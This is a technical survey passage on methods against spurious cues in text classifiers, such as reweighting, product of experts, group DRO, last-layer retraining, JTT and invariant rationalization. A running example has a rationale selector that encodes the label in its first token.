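Subsampling can discard most of the training data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the group sizes for MultiNLI, where 76% of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are labelled "contradiction". The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, so balancing all six leaves 9,126 pairs, or about 4%. Reweighting avoids this loss, but a large network can memorise a few heavily weighted texts instead of learning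 a rule that covers them. In a toy problem from the same paper, reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right moment, while subsampling did not depend on when training stopped.

Another method is to add counterfactual examples to the training data. One kind is a copy of a text with the cue switched and the label unchanged. Adding such a copy of every text gives 2,000 texts, 500 in each group. The other kind keeps the cue and rewrites the text so that the opposite label is correct. This also gives 500 texts per group, and it shows the model which words determine the label.

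For the first-token cue, a program can make the first kind of copy by switching one mask entry, but in ordinary text a person or a language model has to write the edit. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model remove a suspected cue from a text and another check that the correct label had not changed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. They used the edits only to test classifiers, but if such edits were used for training at the same error rate, about 6% of the new texts would have wrong labels. They also acknowledge that an edit cannot hold everything else in the text fixed, so an edited text may contain a new cue, such as phrases the editing model uses often.

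### A biased model that absorbs the cue

A product of experts leaves the data alone and changes the loss. The developer first trains a bias-only model that receives nothing except the cue, such as the hypothesis without the premise. This model then stays fixed while the main model trains on the product of the two outputs:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid X) \propto p(y \mid X)\, b(y \mid X), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \hat{p}(Y \mid X)$$

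Here $p$ is the main model's output and $b$ is the output of the bias-only model, which the developer discards after training. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) justifies the product with Bayes' rule. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent given the label, and the classes are equally common, the main model's factor in the product is exactly what the rest of the text contributes.

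In the running example, $b$ gives a probability of 0.75 to the label that the cue suggests. This is the best estimate possible from the cue alone, so the main model gains nothing by learning the cue too. Suppose the main model uses the words of a text to give the correct label a probability of 0.8. If the cue agrees with the label, the product is 0.92 and the loss is 0.08. If the cue disagrees, as it does in the minority of texts, the product is 0.57 and the loss is 0.56. The minority texts therefore have more influence on training. Without $b$, the main model outputs 0.8 in both cases.

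A simpler variant, described in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020), multiplies each text's loss by $1 - b(Y \mid X)$. The weights here are 0.25 for majority texts and 0.75 for minority texts, the same 1:3 ratio as in group reweighting.

The bias-only model also has to be strong enough. Ko and colleagues used a product of experts on question answering when every training answer was in the first sentence. Their bias model should have ruled out all later sentences, but it was defined so that a position in the first sentence was only about 2.7 times as likely as one elsewhere. BERT's F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose only from 12.1% to 18.7%. A variant that learns how much weight to give the bias model reached 79.8%. The learned weight averaged 7.42, which makes a position in the first sentence about 1,700 times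 as likely as one elsewhere. On answers in the first sentence, BERT lost less than a point with this variant, but XLNet lost five.

Another option is to remove the biased examples. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which such filtering did better than reweighting on some challenge sets but left less training data.

### Training for the worst group

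Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires a group label for every training text. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y, f_\theta(X)) \mid \text{group } g\big]$$

In the running example, the words-only classifier is best under this objective, with a worst-group loss of 0.61 against 1.20 and 1.39 for the other two. No other classifier that uses the same two clues has a lower worst-group loss.

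Group DRO minimises the training loss on the worst group, but a large network can bring that loss near zero by memorising the training set. The objective then no longer favours one rule over another. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found this with BERT on MultiNLI in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. After training to convergence, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for group DRO and 66.0% for ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively.

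Last-layer retraining needs far fewer group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training usually learns the relevant features, but the last layer gives the cue too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network normally, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. In the running example, the network might compute one feature for the words and one for the first slot. The second feature doesn't predict the label in the balanced dataset, so relying on it would not make the new layer more accurate.

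The best evidence for this view comes from images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell water birds from land birds using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% on a plain grey background, so it had learned to recognise the birds. Recovery was less reliable when the cue perfectly predicted the label in training and was much simpler than the object. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

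### When nobody has identified the cue

A first model's mistakes can stand in for group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, a different team from the one behind FR, train an ordinary model for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. A second model, JTT, then minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(X,Y) \in E} H\big(Y, f_\theta(X)\big) + \sum_{(X,Y) \notin E} H\big(Y, f_\theta(X)\big)$$

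If the first model follows the cue in the running example, $E$ contains exactly the 250 minority texts, and $\lambda = 3$ balances the groups. With $\lambda = 6$, the minority texts have a total weight of 1,500 and the others 750, so the opposite rule, "first token kept means negative", is right in two thirds of the weighted data. Finding a good value of $\lambda$ normally takes validation data with group labels.

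Real error sets are much more mixed. On MultiNLI, the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word. The error set contained 67.1% of these pairs, but they made up only 2.2% of the set, because a model makes most of its mistakes for other reasons. The first model also has to stay weak. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the method can fail if the first model overfits, since it then makes few mistakes on the training data. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) instead uses a weak model as the bias-only half of a product of experts. It reports that better results on unfamiliar data came with some loss of accuracy on familiar data.

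Ravuru and Srivastava try to identify unknown cues by having a language model examine unlabelled training texts and write candidate cues as short programs that return true or false. They use statistical tests to discard cues with no reliable link to a label, then edit the texts to find which of the remaining cues a classifier uses. On natural language inference, BERT used nine of ten such cues and RoBERTa used six. One cue multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model used it, so a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model will use a cue. The programs can then assign texts to groups for last-layer retraining. A first-token code would be very easy to write as such a program if the program could read the mask.

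### Using several environments

Some developers have data from several sources, or environments, in which the cue is more reliable in some than in others. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features from which one and the same predictor is optimal in every environment. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, apply the idea to selectors. Their model, InvRat, has two predictors that both read the rationale $Z$. Only the second is also told the environment $E$. With $L_i$ and $L_e$ for their losses, the selector minimises

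$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function such as $h(t) = t$. If knowing the environment helps the second predictor, the rationale contains something whose meaning changes from one environment to the other.

Suppose the 1,000 texts are split into two environments of 500, and the cue agrees with the label in 450 texts of the first and 300 of the second. Using only the cue, the first predictor has a loss of 0.56. The second predictor can rely on the cue more in the first environment than in the second, which lowers its loss to 0.50 and leaves a gap of about 0.06. The words predict the label correctly 70% of the time in both environments, so they leave no gap. With $h(t) = t$, the selector chooses the words over the cue once $\lambda$ is above about 0.77. If the cue had agreed with the label in 375 texts of each environment, there would have been no gap and the method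 could not have detected the cue.

Chang and colleagues tested InvRat on film reviews with commas and full stops planted at the start of sentences. The marks matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% in the two halves of the test data. RNP selected the planted marks in 78.2% of the test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. InvRat never selected them and was 87.1% accurate. A predictor that followed only the marks would have been about 20% accurate, so RNP's predictor must also have used other words, though the marks misled it. Chang and colleagues chose all settings on validation data in which the marks matched the label half the time, and real projects seldom have such data.

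On beer reviews, the environments differed in how strongly the ratings for different aspects were correlated. With 20 tokens kept, InvRat raised rationale F1 from 12.3% to 53.5% on appearance, from 34.3% to 42.6% on aroma and from 21.6% to 48.0% on palate.

The film-review experiment also shows that two remedies can conflict, because a remedy for codes can make an ordinary textual shortcut worse. Chang and colleagues left out the complement predictor of *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* because it could predict the label from any planted marks the selector left out, which would push the selector to include them.

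### Comparisons with careful tuning

Kirichenko and colleagues collected results for several methods on two text datasets. One is CivilComments, where a classifier labels online comments as toxic or not, and the misleading cue is the mention of a demographic group.

| Method | Group labels used | MultiNLI: average | MultiNLI: worst group | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
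| Ordinary training | none | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| JTT | validation set | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| DFR | validation set | 82.1% | 74.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Every special method improves the worst group and costs some average accuracy. But part of the improvement depends on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, with five runs of each, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are their worst-group accuracies, with an average that includes two image datasets:

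| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting by label only | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group subsampling | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

JTT's advantage on MultiNLI disappeared. On the bird pictures, ordinary training reached 85.5% and JTT 85.6%, whereas *Just Train Twice* had reported 72.6% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments worked about as well as JTT, without having to search for mistakes. Group DRO on MultiNLI was the clear exception, beating the next best method, group reweighting (69.6%), by 8.4 points.

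The validation labels matter more than the choice between most of these methods. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the four-dataset average fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 19.7 for JTT and 14.9 for group DRO. So even a method for unknown cues needs someone who knows the groups well enough to label a validation set.

No method is best on every task. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several on BERT with three random seeds. On HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap rule, a weighted product of experts scored 65.0%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary training, and last-layer retraining did not help. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 71.8%, and the weighted product of experts reached 64.7%. SCER, a method from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) that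 constrains a model's internal vectors, scored between those two methods on both tasks (59.6% and 67.1%). Even the best HANS score is modest, since always answering "entailment" gives 50%.

With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, more than BERT with any of the remedies. The weighted product of experts raised RoBERTa's score by only four points. But on CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst group scored three points lower than BERT's with ordinary training. Better pretraining seems to help against some shortcuts but not others. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, so these rankings may not hold for fine-tuned large language models.

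### Groups that move while the selector trains

All these methods assume that a text stays in its group. This holds in the running example because the selector has stopped training. But in joint training the selector produces the cue, and a text changes groups whenever the selector changes its decision about the first token.

Suppose the developer gives each minority text a weight of three, which is correct at the start. The selector then improves its code until it agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 texts. The 100 remaining minority texts now count for 300, so the cue is right in 75% of the weighted data, the same share as before reweighting. Balancing the data would now take a weight of nine. When the code is perfect, the minority groups are empty and no weight can help. In an image experiment in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025),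 emptying the minority groups lowered the worst-group accuracy of one error-based method from 79.1% to 61.5%.

Recomputing the groups takes the developer no extra work, since the mask and the label are both known. But changing the groups during training can make it unstable. The nearest evidence is a test in *Just Train Twice* on the bird pictures, where the usual fixed error set gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Recomputing the set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered this to 77.1% and 72.1% respectively, while recomputing it every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm. That test changed only which pictures were upweighted, whereas a selector also changes the predictor's input.

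Training the selector on a remedy's loss can also strengthen the code. If the selector trains on the worst-group loss, it can lower that loss by emptying the minority groups. In a product of experts whose bias-only model reads the mask, a better code lowers the combined loss through the bias-only model. The selector would therefore have to train on the main predictor's loss alone, and the bias-only model would need regular retraining. InvRat can miss the code because a selector may guess the label equally well in every environment, which makes the code look invariant.

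With a selector, the developer has the advantage of controlling the mask, so the predictor can receive every rationale twice during training, once with the first token and once without. All four groups then have 500 rationales, regardless of how the selector behaves. This doubles the predictor's training computation and sometimes adds or removes a real word. It also blocks only this code, so the selector could start to signal through the second token.

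### Shifting, padding and dropping

Other methods make position an unreliable cue without using groups. Ko and colleagues gave BERT random position numbers during training. For a text of 384 tokens, they drew 384 of the 512 available numbers and sorted them, which preserved the word order. F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose from 12.1% to 34.6%, but F1 on answers inside it fell from 85.8% to 80.7%.

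The protection is weak partly because the position numbers hardly change near the beginning. The first slot keeps the number 1 in 75% of draws, and the twentieth slot gets a number around 27 on average. This would barely disrupt a first-token code. Adding the same random offset to all the numbers would change the first slot's number more, but would also shorten the longest text BERT can process.

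Adding empty slots at the start has the same effect in a recurrent network if they look exactly like dropped tokens, but the number of slots has to vary widely. For example, if the rest of the rationale begins at token 30 and training adds 0 to 9 empty slots, the first selected word arrives in slots 1 to 10 when the selector kept the first token and in slots 30 to 39 when it did not. The predictor can still distinguish the two cases. Adding 0 to 59 slots makes the ranges overlap by about half, but lengthens a 100-token review by 30% on average. Even then, the predictor can still detect a lone word followed by a long gap, wherever the word appears.

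The developer could also drop the first token from every rationale. This removes the code completely but loses one word, which matters in a review that opens with "Disappointing". Dropping it at random in half the texts loses fewer words but only weakens the code. In the running example, the cue would still agree with the label in about 625 of the 1,000 texts, and a planted code of about that strength was enough to damage RNP's rationales.
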